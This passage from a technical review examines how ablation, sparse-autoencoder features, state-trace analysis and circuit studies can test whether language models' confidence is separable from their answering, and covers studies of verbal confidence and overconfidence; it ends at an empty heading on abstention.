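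Neuropsychologists have a similar problem with patients who recover. As Fischer-Baum and Campana pointed out, a patient who reads again after a stroke may be using a weaker route that existed before the injury. That route is similar to a backup head. But a patient's recovery can take months, whereas a network compensates within a single run. Neurologists also cannot hold the rest of a patient's brain in its earlier state to see what the injury alone would have done.

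### Replacement values outside the usual range

Ahmad and colleagues use the same scale to show why standard ablations are hard to compare. Suppose a neuron has activity x on one statement and x′ on a matching statement with the opposite verdict. Replacing x with a value v sets the strength of the signal to

$$\lambda(v) = \frac{2(m - v)}{x' - x}, \qquad m = \frac{x + x'}{2}$$

If the neuron's activity is 6 on a true statement and 4 on its false partner, the neutral value is 5. Zero-ablation gives λ = −5 for the true statement, which puts the neuron five times as far from neutral as the false statement does, in the same direction. For the false statement λ is 5, so the ablation strengthens the existing signal. In both cases, zero-ablation pushes the neuron strongly towards "false" rather than removing its information.

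Mean-ablation is close to neutral on average but not for every pair. If the neuron's mean over all statements is 5.5 and its activity on one pair is 5.1 and 4.9, replacing its activity with the mean gives λ = 5 for the true statement. The dose grows as the difference within a pair shrinks. Outside the range from −1 to 1, the responses of later directions also levelled off, so the straight lines stopped holding. Results at such doses are poor evidence about how the model normally works.

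Resampling replaces the neuron's activity with its activity on another randomly chosen input, which avoids values that never occur. But it can still produce combinations that never occur, such as activity from a question about music alongside activity from one about geography. The results are also noisy, so *The Hydra Effect* used replacement values from 15 other prompts.

The choice of replacement can determine whether calibration gets worse. Suppose F supplies everything that distinguishes the model's confident answers from its unsure ones, and the model is right 70% of the time. Mean-ablation might give every answer a confidence of 0.70, for a calibration error of zero. Resampling might assign 0.90 to a random half of the answers and 0.50 to the rest, for a calibration error of 0.20. Both ablations remove the same information and give an AUROC of 0.50.

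### Directions that activate an unused pathway

Intervening on a direction or subspace carries a further risk, because the direction may combine activity that has no effect on later layers with activity that could affect them but normally doesn't. Suppose one neuron is 1 when the model is confident and −1 when it is unsure, but no later layer uses it. Later layers lower the model's confidence when a second neuron is negative, but that neuron stays at 0 on all the test questions. Neither neuron explains why the model's confidence varies across those questions.

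Now suppose researchers ablate the direction that points equally along both neurons. On a confident question the activity is (1, 0), and removing the part along this direction leaves

$$(1, 0) - (0.5, 0.5) = (0.5, -0.5)$$

The second neuron is now negative, so confidence falls. Patching has the same problem. If researchers take the value along this direction from an unsure question and insert it into a confident one, the activity changes from (1, 0) to (0, −1). The intervention works through a pathway that was inactive in every normal run. The direction still appears to carry confidence, because it tracks confidence in normal runs and intervening on it changes confidence.

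Patching both neurons completely would reveal the error, because the activity would become (−1, 0), as on the unsure question, and confidence would not change. It is therefore a warning sign when an effect appears after researchers patch part of the activity but disappears when they patch all of it.

Researchers have not settled how often this happens in practice. Ahmad and colleagues note that some researchers have reported effects through dormant pathways and that others dispute this interpretation. A neuron that is constant on 1,000 factual questions might also vary on other inputs, in which case it is not unused. The risk is probably greatest when researchers search for the direction with the largest effect, since the search would favour such combinations.

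### How a dictionary can divide one signal differently

SAEs trained on the same model can divide the same activity into different features. In feature splitting, a larger SAE replaces one general feature with several specific ones. A small SAE might have one feature for doubt, while a larger one has separate features for doubt about dates, names and places. Ablating only the feature for doubt about dates would then have little effect on 1,000 mixed questions, even if the model uses a single signal for all doubt.

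In feature absorption, a general feature remains but is inactive in some cases it should cover, because more specific features represent those cases instead. Suppose the model's activity is 2d when it is in doubt and 2d + t when the doubt is about a date, where d and t are directions of length 1 at right angles. The SAE could represent doubt about a date with two active features, one for d and one for t, but training penalises active features. Miao and colleagues use a penalty that multiplies each feature's strength by the length of its direction, which gives the two features a total penalty of 2 + 1 = 3. A single feature for the combination 2d + t has a penalty of √5, or about 2.24, and reconstructs the activity equally well. The SAE may therefore learn the combined feature and leave the general one inactive when the doubt is about a date.

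Ablating the general doubt feature would then leave doubt about dates intact, and ablating a feature labelled "dates" would remove it. The researchers might conclude that the model has two mechanisms for doubt, even though the division comes from the SAE's training penalty. For the same reason, ablating F might leave answers intact only because other features in the dictionary have absorbed the part of F's signal that answering uses.

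The activity that an SAE decomposes may also be temporary. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (Patrawala, Feng and colleagues, 2026) found that in five of seven model families, each layer partly reversed what the previous layer had added to the residual stream, on nearly all tokens. The average cosine similarity between adjacent layers' contributions was about −0.2, where 1 means the same direction and −1 means opposite directions. When the researchers doubled one layer's contribution, the next layer opposed it more strongly. They suggest that each layer adds several candidate features and the next layer removes the wrong ones, though they did not test this explanation. If they are right, F could be a candidate that the next layer normally removes.

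### Signals spread over many features

Two studies from 2026 suggest that no single SAE feature carries much of a model's information about correctness. *The Confidence Manifold* (Cho, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether each of the 24,576 features in an SAE for GPT-2 correlated with whether an answer in the model's input was right. After correction for multiple tests, 307 features correlated significantly with correctness. The strongest correlation was 0.238, so no feature accounted for more than 6% of the variation, compared with at least 35% for a linear probe. These are correlations rather than effects of ablation, and the SAE reads layer 6, while the researchers' best probe for this model used a later layer.

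A signal spread over many SAE features can still occupy only a few dimensions, because one direction can be a mixture of hundreds of features. Cho and colleagues also trained probes on 11 models after reducing each model's activity to a few dimensions chosen for their relation to correctness. The probes worked best with two to eight dimensions and got worse with more. "Distributed" therefore describes the signal relative to a particular dictionary of features, and the model itself may use only a few directions.

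Cho and colleagues tested one such direction by adding it to the activity of Qwen2-7B as the model answered 617 questions about common misconceptions. The error rate rose from 56% to 61% when they pushed one way and fell to 52% when they pushed the other. Random directions changed the rate by less than one percentage point. This is good evidence that the direction affects the model's behaviour, but the result does not parallel F, because the direction changes which answers the model gives. The direction also may not be a general signal of correctness. The corresponding direction for another set of questions was almost at right angles to it, and probes trained on one set often did little better than chance on others.

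Miao and colleagues ablated 300 features one at a time and found tiny effects, but those effects could still matter together. If the effects are additive, removing all 300 features would raise calibration error by about 0.04. If the features are redundant, the increase could be much larger. Miao and colleagues did combine the most influential features, but to steer the model, not to ablate them together. Steering with 128 features didn't help, since calibration error rose by 0.0014 and accuracy fell by 0.12 percentage points.

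Their trained probe did much better, reducing Mistral-7B's calibration error on MMLU from 0.185 to 0.033. But the probe corrects the answer probabilities from outside the model, so its success doesn't show that the model uses the same information to set its own confidence. The failure of single features and the success of the probe are therefore compatible with a signal that is spread out, redundant, or unused by the model.

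### Damage without a target

Untargeted damage can affect calibration more than accuracy. *The Source of Competence Shapes Metacognition in Language Models* (2026) compared models whose abilities had been reduced in different ways, including smaller size, partial loss of memory, shortened reasoning and quantisation. Quantisation stores a model's weights with fewer bits, which changes nearly all of them slightly. Models with comparable accuracy often differed greatly in calibration and overconfidence, and partial or outdated knowledge led to more overconfidence than no knowledge at all.

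*Quantisation Reshapes the Metacognitive Geometry of Language Models* (Cacioli, 2026) cites an earlier finding that 4-bit quantisation increases calibration error and mainly affects answers the model was already unsure about. This doesn't show that quantisation removes a component for confidence. If ablating F has no larger effect than quantisation does, a slight general disturbance is enough to explain it.

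Cacioli's experiment shows that the choice of measure can change the conclusion. It tested Llama-3-8B-Instruct on the same 3,000 trivia questions with 16-bit weights and with weights of about 5 bits. For questions about arts and literature, the ratio of meta-d′ to d′ fell from 1.54 at 16 bits to 0.61 at about 5 bits, which moved the subject from best to worst of four. The AUROC for the same subject went from 0.68 to 0.71 and was the highest of the four both times.

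Cacioli attributes the changes in the ratio to d′, whose difference between the versions varied by subject. But d′ was below 0.9 in every subject, and the ratio is unstable at such low values, so some of the change may be noise. The stable ranking by AUROC is also limited evidence, because two random rankings of four subjects match one time in 24. Researchers who use the ratio to compare a model before and after ablating F should first check that d′ is well above zero, and should also report the AUROC.

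### Controls for the feature-F experiment

Random control features should come from the same layer as F, be active about as often, and change the residual stream by a similar amount when researchers remove them. To match their controls, Gong and colleagues drew 5,000 random sets of three heads and kept the 16 closest to the main heads in depth, damage to the task and change in the model's output. Removing these sets did not reveal the known backups (AUROC 0.40), so the original result depended on which heads they removed. Sixteen controls would be too few for F, because F would have the largest effect by chance one time in 17. Quantisation is a useful additional control because it involves no choice of features.

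Varying the dose can reveal shared evidence if the doses go past zero. Researchers could pair questions that the model answers with equal confidence but in opposite ways, then move F step by step from its value on one question to its value on the other. If F carries only confidence, the two values should be about the same, and swapping them should change little. If F is like b in the two-part example, the swap will reduce confidence and often reverse the answer. Keeping F between its two natural values also avoids the extreme doses that zero-ablation can produce.

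A joint ablation can test whether a backup preserves accuracy when F is removed. The researchers would remove F, then ablate other features one at a time and look for any whose effect on accuracy has grown. They would repeat the search after removing a matched random feature instead, and confirm the candidates on new questions. If removing F and a candidate together lowers accuracy by much more than the sum of their separate effects, answering also depended on F. Finding no such candidate is weaker evidence, because the backup may itself be spread over many features.

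Finally, the result should not depend on one replacement value or one SAE. The researchers can repeat the ablation with zero, the mean and resampled values, and compare the changes in accuracy, AUROC and calibration error. In a second SAE, they should look for F's direction rather than for a feature with the same label. If the second SAE splits F into several features, they can find the combination that best reproduces its direction and remove that. If only ablating the original feature impairs confidence and spares answers, the dissociation probably reflects how the first SAE divided the model's activity.

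## Comparing accuracy and confidence across many ablations

A single ablation produces one change in accuracy and one in confidence, which many accounts can explain. Researchers can rule out more of these accounts by damaging a model in many ways and checking whether the two measures always move together. Teplica, Liu and colleagues (2025) did this with eight language models in *SCIURus*. They concluded that models use largely the same parts to answer factual questions and to represent their uncertainty. Their conclusion seems to conflict with the dissociations that Patel and colleagues found when they suppressed individual features.

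### One curve for many conditions

State-trace analysis, which the psychologist Donald Bamber introduced in 1979, suits this kind of data. It plots one measure against the other, with one point for each condition. If the conditions differ in only one hidden quantity, such as how much of a shared resource is left, all the points lie on one curve. If each measure also only rises or only falls as that quantity increases, as Dunn and Kirsner require for a single process, the curve is monotone (it never changes direction).

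Suppose researchers apply a general disturbance to the model in the feature-F example at three strengths, and also ablate F:

| Condition | Accuracy | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Intact | 0.70 | 0.87 |
| Mild general damage | 0.70 | 0.78 |
| Moderate general damage | 0.62 | 0.70 |
| Severe general damage | 0.50 | 0.60 |
| F ablated | 0.70 | 0.62 |

A monotone increasing curve fits the first four rows, even though they include a single dissociation, in which mild damage lowers AUROC and leaves accuracy unchanged. Ashby and Bamber (2022) prove in *State trace analysis* that such a curve fits a set of conditions exactly when no two of them form a double dissociation, with one condition better on the first measure and worse on the second. Their proof treats the sum of each condition's two scores as the hidden quantity. In the first four rows the sums are 1.57, 1.48, 1.32 and 1.10, and neither score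 rises as the sum falls.

The last row doesn't fit a single-resource explanation. Ablating F leaves accuracy higher but AUROC lower than moderate general damage does, so the resource would have to be both more and less depleted. Without the rows for general damage, ablating F would show only another single dissociation, which a single curve allows.

The method uses only the order of the scores, so researchers don't need a common scale for accuracy and confidence. Psychologists more often check whether a manipulation has a larger effect on one task than on another, which assumes that scores rise in a straight line with the underlying quantity. Stephens, Matzke and Hayes (2019), in *Disappearing dissociations in experimental psychology*, dropped that assumption and re-analysed results from nine papers on reasoning and 28 on category learning, all cited as evidence for two separate processes.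 Many of the results were compatible with a single curve. Ashby and Bamber object that the dissociations have not disappeared, because almost all the category-learning results were single dissociations, which one curve permits. Both sides can be right, because the dissociations are still in the data but don't on their own count against a single underlying quantity.

### What a departure from the curve shows

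If the points don't fit one curve, at least two quantities differ between the conditions. Ashby and Bamber stress that the number of quantities is not the number of systems or processes, and illustrate this with a cannon. Researchers vary the gunpowder, the weight of the ball and the angle of the barrel, and record the ball's maximum height, time in the air and distance. The ball's initial speed and direction account for all the results. Observers could describe the flight as a single process governed by Newton's laws, as two processes, one setting the speed and one the direction, or as two processes consisting of vertical and horizontal motion, and the plot can't show which description is right.

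The choice of measures matters too. The height h and the time in the air t both depend only on the initial vertical speed, and g is the acceleration due to gravity, so

$$h = \frac{g\,t^2}{8}$$

A plot of height against time is therefore a single curve, however the researchers vary speed and angle. They can detect the second quantity only if they also plot distance. Similarly, a language model's accuracy and one measure of its confidence could follow a single curve while another measure of confidence departed from it.

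Yeates, Wills and colleagues (2014), in *State-Trace Analysis*, obtained two curves from a kind of network that most psychologists would call a single system. They trained each small recurrent network on one of two kinds of sequence and plotted how well the networks learned one kind against how well they learned the other, at seven points during training. Networks with a learning rate of 0.15 followed one curve, and otherwise identical networks with a learning rate of 0.4 followed another. The points differed in both amount of training and learning rate, but no network had a second system.

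Studies of people show what the second quantity might be for confidence. In *Accounts of the confidence-accuracy relation in recognition memory*, Busey, Tunnicliff and colleagues (2000) applied state-trace analysis to memory for faces. They varied how long or how brightly each face appeared and whether participants could rehearse it afterwards. They concluded that confidence and accuracy depend on the same information in some circumstances and on different information in others. In a 2026 review, *Confidence-accuracy dissociations in perceptual decision making*, Rahnev counts well over 50 perception studies from the last 15 years in which confidence and accuracy dissociated. In one, participants judged which of two overlaid striped patterns had the higher contrast. They were more confident when both patterns had high contrast than when both had low contrast, but no more accurate.

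Accuracy in that task depends on the difference between the patterns, while confidence also depends on their overall strength. Overall strength is a property of the stimulus, so this explanation doesn't need a second-order process. A language model's confidence might similarly depend on how far the leading answer is ahead of the others and how familiar the question looks. If F carried the familiarity signal, ablating it would produce a point off the curve without removing any self-monitoring.

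### How SCIURus measured the two effects

Teplica and colleagues studied Llama 2, Llama 3 and Gemma 2 models with 2 to 13 billion parameters. They measured confidence with a probe called P(IK), short for "probability that I know". They had each model answer every question 32 times and recorded the share of correct answers. They then trained the probe to predict this share from the last layer's activity at the end of the question, before the model began to answer. If a model got a question right 47% of the time, the probe's output should be 0.47.

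They used three kinds of intervention. In causal tracing, they asked a question such as "What is the religion of Abdullah Ahmad Badawi?" and set the input vectors for the name to zero, so the model no longer knew who the question was about. They then restored the normal activity at one layer and one token position and measured how far two quantities recovered: the probability m of the correct first token and the probe's output p. If answering and confidence use the same parts, restoring a given location should bring both back by the same proportion:

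$$\frac{\hat{m} - m_{corrupted}}{m_{clean} - m_{corrupted}} = \frac{p_{restored} - p_{corrupted}}{p_{clean} - p_{corrupted}}$$

For example, if zeroing the name lowers p from 0.8 to 0.2 and restoring one location brings it back to 0.5, p has recovered halfway. If m fell from 0.9 to 0.1, the prediction is that m also recovers halfway, to 0.5.

In single-block ablation, they zeroed the output of one attention or MLP block at a time and compared the change in accuracy with the change in the probe's average output, over all questions in a dataset. Large models often withstand the loss of one block, so in a third method they zeroed a random fifth of the blocks, 2,000 times for each model and dataset. They then used linear regression to estimate how much each block contributes to accuracy and to the probe's output.

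### How closely the effects matched

Teplica and colleagues scored the match with R², the share of the variation in one measure that the prediction accounts for. A value of 1 means the prediction is perfect, 0 means it is no better than always guessing the average, and a negative value means it is worse than that. They also shuffled the results among locations many times to see how good a match would arise by chance.

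Causal tracing gave the closest match. R² was above 0.6 in most cases, and the match was better than chance (p < 0.05) in 403 of 414 combinations of model and question. For single-block ablation, the match was better than chance in 36 of 38 pairs of model and dataset. The reported median R² is 0.33, although the values listed for individual pairs have a median of about 0.5. With random sets of blocks, the match was better than chance in 31 of 32 pairs, but the estimated contributions to accuracy and to the probe's output shared only 6% to 53% of their variation. Noise may account for part of this mismatch, because the regressions usually explained little of the variation in accuracy.

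The effects on two measures can match far better than chance and still match poorly. For Llama 2 13B on the WebQuestions dataset, R² was −0.78, but the match was far better than in the shuffled data (p < 0.0001). Blocks with larger effects on one measure tended to have larger effects on the other, but the sizes of the effects did not agree.

### Curved plots and points off the curve

Plotting m against p for all the restored locations gives a state-trace plot for one question. The points often follow a bent line, which Teplica and colleagues call convex. They explain that an intervention usually changes p more than m because the answer is more resilient than the probe. For instance, damage might halve the probe's output but hardly reduce the probability of the answer. A researcher who tested only that intervention would report a single dissociation, with impaired confidence and intact answering,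 even if every point lay on one curve.

The proportional prediction is a straight line, so a curved relationship lowers R² even when a single hidden quantity explains everything. Teplica and colleagues attribute the imperfect fit partly to such curvature and partly to small differences between the parts of the network used for answering and those used for confidence. State-trace analysis could separate these explanations, using a test described by Stephens and colleagues. The test fits the closest monotone curve to the data, then uses simulations to check whether the remaining deviations are larger than measurement error would produce.

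At least one departure from the curve looks systematic. The question "What is the owner of Google Street View?" contains its own answer, Google. When Teplica and colleagues restored the activity at that word, the probability of the correct answer fell below its level in the corrupted run, while the probe's output rose. The two runs therefore form a double dissociation, which no single rising curve can fit. The same thing often happened with other questions that contained their own answer. Teplica and colleagues suggest that the model suppresses recent input tokens, which prevents needless copying. This suppression would be a second quantity, unrelated to self-assessment, that affects the answer more than it affects the probe's output.

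They also observed that information about the answer and about uncertainty often reaches the last token position through attention heads in different layers. They think these small differences suggest that the probe uses the answering mechanism directly, but one could at least as naturally read the separate routes as evidence of partial separation.

### What shared blocks can show

One reason these associations may not reflect a shared mechanism is that the components tested are large. A 32-layer model has only 64 attention and MLP blocks, and each contributes to many tasks. If one group of neurons in a block recalled facts and another adjusted confidence, zeroing the whole block would impair both, just as a stroke that destroys two neighbouring brain areas can impair two unrelated abilities. Causal tracing is even coarser when it restores the entire residual stream at one position, because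 this restores all the information in that vector. At the last position of the last layer, m and p must both recover completely, since both are computed from that vector.

General damage can also create an association. Teplica and colleagues acknowledge that zeroing an early or late MLP block sometimes ruins a model's ability to produce coherent language. Accuracy then collapses, and the probe receives activity unlike anything in its training data. A few such blocks could produce much of the association, and shuffling doesn't control for this because it breaks up the effects of general damage too. A better control would be a second probe for something unrelated to correctness, such as the topic of the question. If its output changed most when researchers removed the same blocks, the association would not be specific to confidence.

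One of the study's results suggests that general damage matters. Balanced accuracy averages a probe's success on right and wrong answers. For Llama 2 13B on one set of science questions, it was 0.50, which a probe could match by giving the same verdict on every question. The probe's outputs may still have ranked the questions to some extent, but they were poor evidence of which answers were right. Yet R² in the single-block experiment was 0.84, one of the highest values in the study. The probe's average output can therefore track accuracy across ablations even if the probe is of little use for judging individual answers.

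Averages can also hide the kind of effect imagined for F. In the version of that example where ablation destroys discrimination, mean confidence rises only from 0.69 to 0.70 and accuracy doesn't change, so the single-block analysis would show almost no effect on either measure.

The analysis also ignores the direction of changes in the probe's output. Teplica and colleagues used absolute changes because severe damage sometimes increases the output. But if ablating a block lowers accuracy by 0.3 and raises the probe's average output by 0.3, the model becomes less accurate but apparently more confident. The single-block analysis counts this as perfect agreement, although it is a double dissociation on a state-trace plot.

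Another problem is that the probe was trained to predict whether the model's answer will be right from the vector the model is about to use to compute that answer. A natural way to do this is to measure how strongly the vector supports the leading answer, so anything that weakens this support would also lower the probe's output. The association may therefore come from how the researchers measured confidence. It is also weak evidence about any assessment the model makes after answering, because the probe reads the activity before then.

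Teplica and colleagues call the shared use of parts "uncertainty introspection". A first-order account explains the evidence more simply. On this account, the computation that produces the answer leaves signs of how well it is going, and the probe detects them, so the model could produce these results without representing its own states.

### Comparing circuits directly

Researchers can also find the parts that each task needs and compare them. Hanna, Belinkov and Pezzelle (2025), in *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?*, did this for ten tasks in five models. Five tasks concerned the form of language, such as making a verb agree with its subject, and five concerned its use, such as naming a country's capital. For each task, they looked for a circuit, a small set of connections between attention heads and MLP blocks. The circuit had to preserve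 at least 85% of the model's performance when they replaced all activity outside it with activity from a different prompt.

The comparison depends on how researchers define similarity. Suppose the circuit for answering has 100 connections, the circuit for confidence has 400, and they share 80. Intersection over union divides the shared connections by all the connections in either circuit, which gives 80/420, or 0.19, and suggests that the circuits are mostly separate. Recall, the share of one circuit that the other contains, is 80% for the answering circuit but only 20% for the confidence circuit. We would expect both results if confidence required most of the answering computation and a good deal more.

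Hanna and colleagues also measured cross-task faithfulness, which is how well the circuit for one task performs another:

$$F = \frac{m_C - m_\emptyset}{m - m_\emptyset}$$

Here m is the intact model's performance on the second task, m_C is its performance with only the first task's circuit working normally, and m_∅ is its performance when all activity comes from the other prompt. A value of 1 means the first circuit is enough for the second task.

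The measures gave different results. Median intersection over union was 0.15 between two form tasks and 0.11 between a form task and a use task, so the form tasks barely stood out as a group. They did cluster apart from use tasks in cross-task faithfulness, where the median was 0.11 among form tasks and 0.01 or 0.05 between form and use tasks, depending on the direction. Even 0.11 is low, since one form task's circuit then typically recovers about a tenth of the performance on another.

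The size of the units also mattered. Circuits made of individual connections contained about 0.7% to 3% of a model's connections on average, while circuits made of whole heads and blocks took up around a quarter of the model. Every circuit included every MLP block, whether the task involved grammar or geography. Removing one of these blocks would therefore probably affect two tasks even if they shared few connections. This is a good reason not to infer from shared blocks that answering and confidence share a mechanism.

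Cross-task faithfulness would suit the question about confidence because it can be high in one direction and low in the other. If confidence needs the answering computation plus a further stage, the confidence circuit should be able to produce the answers, but the answering circuit alone should fail to produce normal confidence. If confidence is only a by-product of answering, the answering circuit should be enough to produce both.

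### Reconciling layers with features

Patel and colleagues studied Llama-3.1-8B, a close relative of the Llama 3 8B that Teplica and colleagues studied, and both groups used MMLU questions. In Llama-3.1-8B, zeroing whole blocks produced an association between accuracy and confidence (R² = 0.67). This is compatible with the finding that suppressing a selected set of features sharply reduced entropy and hardly changed accuracy.

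Each block may contain some features that serve answering and others that serve confidence, so that only a fine intervention separates them. Alternatively, removing a few features may just do less damage than removing a whole block. On a bent curve, a little damage changes confidence and spares the answer, while more damage impairs both, so a single shared quantity could explain both studies. If so, the points for feature ablations should lie on the curve that general damage traces, whereas they should fall off it if the features serve confidence specifically.

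Patel and colleagues' results do not fit a single rising curve of accuracy against confidence. When they suppressed all the mixed features that individually reduced entropy, accuracy fell and the model's probabilities became more concentrated. Explaining lower accuracy with higher confidence requires a second quantity, but a change in the scale of the logits would be enough. The single-block analysis would have counted this result as an association because it ignores whether confidence rose or fell.

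The two groups also measured confidence differently, one with entropy and the other with a probe. Entropy depends on the scale of the logits, but the probe might not detect a change in scale. If the probe read the residual stream before the final normalisation, an entropy neuron could flatten the answer probabilities by writing to a direction that the probe gave no weight. The same ablation would then dissociate answering from confidence as measured by entropy, but leave both intact as measured by the probe.

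To compare the findings properly, researchers would need to ablate blocks, selected features and matched random features at several strengths, in one model and on the same questions. They could then plot the AUROC of the token probabilities against accuracy, and do the same for the probe. If ablating the selected features lowered both AUROCs more than general damage did at the same accuracy, neither the size of the ablated unit nor the choice of measure could explain the dissociation. If only the AUROC of the token probabilities showed this extra drop, the features would more likely act on the model's output than on the information about correctness that the probe detects.

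## Intervening on confidence that the model states in words

Suppose researchers extend the feature-F experiment to stated confidence. The model answers a question, the researchers copy the question and answer into a new prompt, and the model rates its answer from 0 to 100. They ablate F only while the model produces the rating. The ratings get worse, and accuracy stays at 70%. The accuracy result is uninformative because the model answered before the ablation, so even ablating half the network at that stage would leave accuracy at 70%.

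The same problem arises within one continuous text. In a transformer, each position receives information only from earlier positions, so a change made after the answer cannot affect it. Unchanged accuracy is evidence only if the intervention acts before or during the answer.

Miao and Ungar (2026), in *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, used both designs. They steered models by adding to the residual stream a multiple of a direction that distinguishes high from low ratings. In one design, Llama-3.1-8B only rated its chance of solving a problem, and steering moved its average rating on MMLU questions from 19 to 88. This produced a dissociation, but accuracy came from a separate run without steering, so it could not change. In the other design, the model gave a rating and then solved the problem in the same steered run. The further steering moved the ratings,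 the more accuracy fell, so this design produced an association.

The association has its own confound, because a model that rates first can read its rating while it solves the problem. *Language Models Steer on Injected Uncertainty Tokens* (2026) reports that models act on such text. The researchers cut off a chain of reasoning just after a mistaken step, added a tag giving 95%, 50% or 10% confidence, and let the model continue. Miao and Ungar's steering may therefore have lowered accuracy partly through the written rating. Researchers could check this by overwriting the rating with a fixed number before the model starts to solve the problem.

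A fixed answer still helps researchers trace how the model arrives at a rating, because it holds constant what the model has to judge.

### A judgement stored just after the answer

*How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence*, from March 2026, examines when a model works out its confidence rating. The model might do this only when asked, or it might do it while processing the answer and store the result for later. The researchers showed Gemma 3 27B trivia questions with its own earlier answers, then asked it to choose one of ten phrases, from "No chance" to "Almost certain". Activity at the newline between the answer and this request cannot depend on the request, because the request comes later in the text.

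The newline nevertheless carried information about the rating. When the researchers replaced the activity there with activity from a low-confidence question, the rating of a high-confidence answer fell, and the reverse swap raised ratings. Any swap brings in activity from a different question and may disrupt the model, so they also swapped between questions with similar confidence as a baseline. Swaps across confidence levels had larger effects than this baseline, peaking at layer 26. Swapping the next token's activity had no such effect.

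They then traced the route by preventing some positions from attending to others, 12 layers at a time. For this they used a short prompt that asks for a digit from 0 to 9:

| Blocked route | Ratings that changed, at most |
|---|---|
| From question and answer to the final position | about 10% |
| From the token after the newline to the final position (control) | about 10% |
| From the newline to the final position | about 21% |
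| From the answer to the newline | about 20% |

Blocking the route into the newline had its largest effect in layers 22 to 28, and blocking the route out of it had its largest effect in layers 30 to 36. This order suggests that information moves from the answer to the newline first, and from there to the final position later. Most ratings stayed the same under each block, though. With the longer prompt, blocking the direct route from the newline to the final position had no effect, probably because the signal could travel through more than a hundred tokens of instructions. Blocking every later token's access to the newline changed 20% of ratings. Blocking their access to the last token of the answer changed 50%, but only 20% changed when the newline alone kept its access. Much of the signal therefore passes through the newline, but some takes other routes.

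So the model evaluates its answer before it processes the request to state its confidence. It may not do this after every answer, because the prompt opens by introducing an answer that the model gave earlier, and this may be enough to trigger an evaluation. Researchers could test this by looking for the same signal after ordinary answers in ordinary conversations.

The average log-probability of the answer's tokens explained only 8.4% of the variation in ratings, and activity at the newline explained substantially more. Yet the log-probabilities predicted correctness better than the ratings did, with an AUROC of 0.75 against 0.71. The paper concludes that the ratings draw on a richer evaluation of how well the answer fits the question, in line with second-order accounts of confidence. But an average over tokens is a crude summary of the first-order evidence. A model may put nearly all its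 probability on Canberra but split it between "Canberra" and "Canberra, Australia", which lowers the token probabilities even though both wordings give the same answer. Judging how well an answer fits the question can also be a first-order process.

*How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors* argues further for a second-order reading. A model that always picks the most probable token gives its chosen answer more probability than any alternative, so these probabilities never favor another answer. To catch an error, the model needs a later evaluation that can give a different result from the first. The paper is right that a later evaluation is needed, but a second look at the question and answer would be enough.

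### Components that inflate the rating

Zhao, He and colleagues (2026), in *Wired for Overconfidence*, looked for the parts of a model that make its confidence ratings too high. They had two small models, Qwen2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B, answer questions and rate their confidence in each answer from 0 to 99. When an answer was wrong, they replaced it in the text with the correct one and kept the cases where this sharply reduced the model's preference for high ratings over low ones. They then traced this drop to particular attention heads and MLP blocks. The most important components were mostly in the middle and late layers and were largely the same across three sets of questions. Cutting the 3,000 most important of more than 500,000 connections removed about three quarters of the preference for high ratings.

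To reduce overconfidence, the researchers intervened on the top ten components at the last position before the rating. They either mean-ablated each component or subtracted part of an overconfidence direction (steering). The table shows the results for Llama on PopQA, a set of factual questions. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the rating, as a fraction, and the outcome (1 for a right answer, 0 for a wrong one).

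| Intervention | Calibration error | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.570 | 0.495 |
| Mean ablation | 0.018 | 0.161 |
| Steering, strength 0.5 | 0.063 | 0.146 |
| Steering, strength 0.6 | 0.020 | 0.161 |

Accuracy could not change, since the researchers intervened only after the model had answered. The gain in calibration may be mostly a change of scale. Mean ablation lowers all confidence ratings because the average it uses came from prompts in which the true answer had reduced the model's preference for high numbers. This helps most when a model is usually wrong but states high confidence. On MMLU, where Llama was less overconfident, mean ablation reduced calibration error only from 0.171 to 0.166.

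Zhao and colleagues do not report AUROC, but the Brier scores suggest that the best-calibrated ratings had lost information. Mean ablation gave a lower calibration error than steering at strength 0.5, but a worse Brier score. The answers were the same in both cases, so the ratings probably separated right answers from wrong ones less well after mean ablation. For comparison, a model that is right on 20% of questions and rates every answer at 20 has a calibration error of zero and a Brier score of 0.16. Platt scaling, which fits a curve to the finished ratings from outside the model, had an even lower calibration error than mean ablation, 0.008 on held-out questions.

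A control experiment on Qwen shows that the components do not detect whether an answer is true. In one example, the model had said that Henry Feilden was an architect, when he was a politician. Replacing such wrong answers with the true ones lowered the preference for high numbers by 8.5 logits on average. Replacing them with other plausible errors, such as a different wrong occupation, lowered it by 7.7, and using an unrelated phrase such as "board game" lowered it by 8.7. Zhao and colleagues conclude that the model is confident in what it said, whether or not it is true. A first-order account also predicts this, because the model gave the answer that had the most support, and any replacement has less.

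They also compared these components with those that retrieve the answer. Only three of the top ten were the same, which they contrast with the shared parts that Teplica and colleagues reported. But one task ends in a number and the other in a name, and the late layers would probably differ between any two such tasks. A better comparison would be with another numerical rating, such as how long the answer is. Researchers could also reverse the scale, so that 0 means certain. Suppressing the components should then raise the number if they carry confidence, but still lower it if they merely favour large numbers.

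### Signal, report and policy

An intervention on stated confidence may impair the signal, the report or the policy. The signal is the internal state that distinguishes answers likely to be right from answers likely to be wrong. The report is the translation of that signal into words or numbers. The policy is how the model uses the signal to decide what to do, such as whether to answer at all. The reversed scale would separate impairment of the signal from impairment of the report.

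Neurologists use several tasks to separate similar functions. A patient who cannot name a comb, but can show how to use it and match it with a brush, still recognises it and has lost only the ability to retrieve its name. A patient who fails all three tasks may no longer recognise the comb. Knowledge can also fail to guide action, as in some patients with frontal damage who can state the rule of a card-sorting test but keep breaking it. An examiner who asked only for names would confuse the first two patients, and a researcher who asks a language model only for confidence ratings could make the same mistake.

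The forecasting model that Sarfati and colleagues studied probably had an intact signal but a distorted report. Its ratings ranked forecasts about as well as a probe did and were nearly calibrated below 0.5, but forecasts it rated 0.75 came true only 44% of the time. In the experiment with tags, the models had a working policy, because they acted on uncertainty that someone else had written down. Their own ratings rarely reflected the errors, so either the signal or the report was missing.

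A model's choices sometimes reflect its uncertainty better than its stated confidence does. *Evidence for Limited Metacognition in LLMs* (2025) describes a Delegate Game, in which a model either answers a question or passes it on. After the researchers controlled for surface cues of difficulty, most models' choices were more closely related to the entropy of their ordinary answers than their stated confidence was. Researchers who relied on stated confidence would therefore find less evidence of self-knowledge in these models.

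### Confidence and abstention

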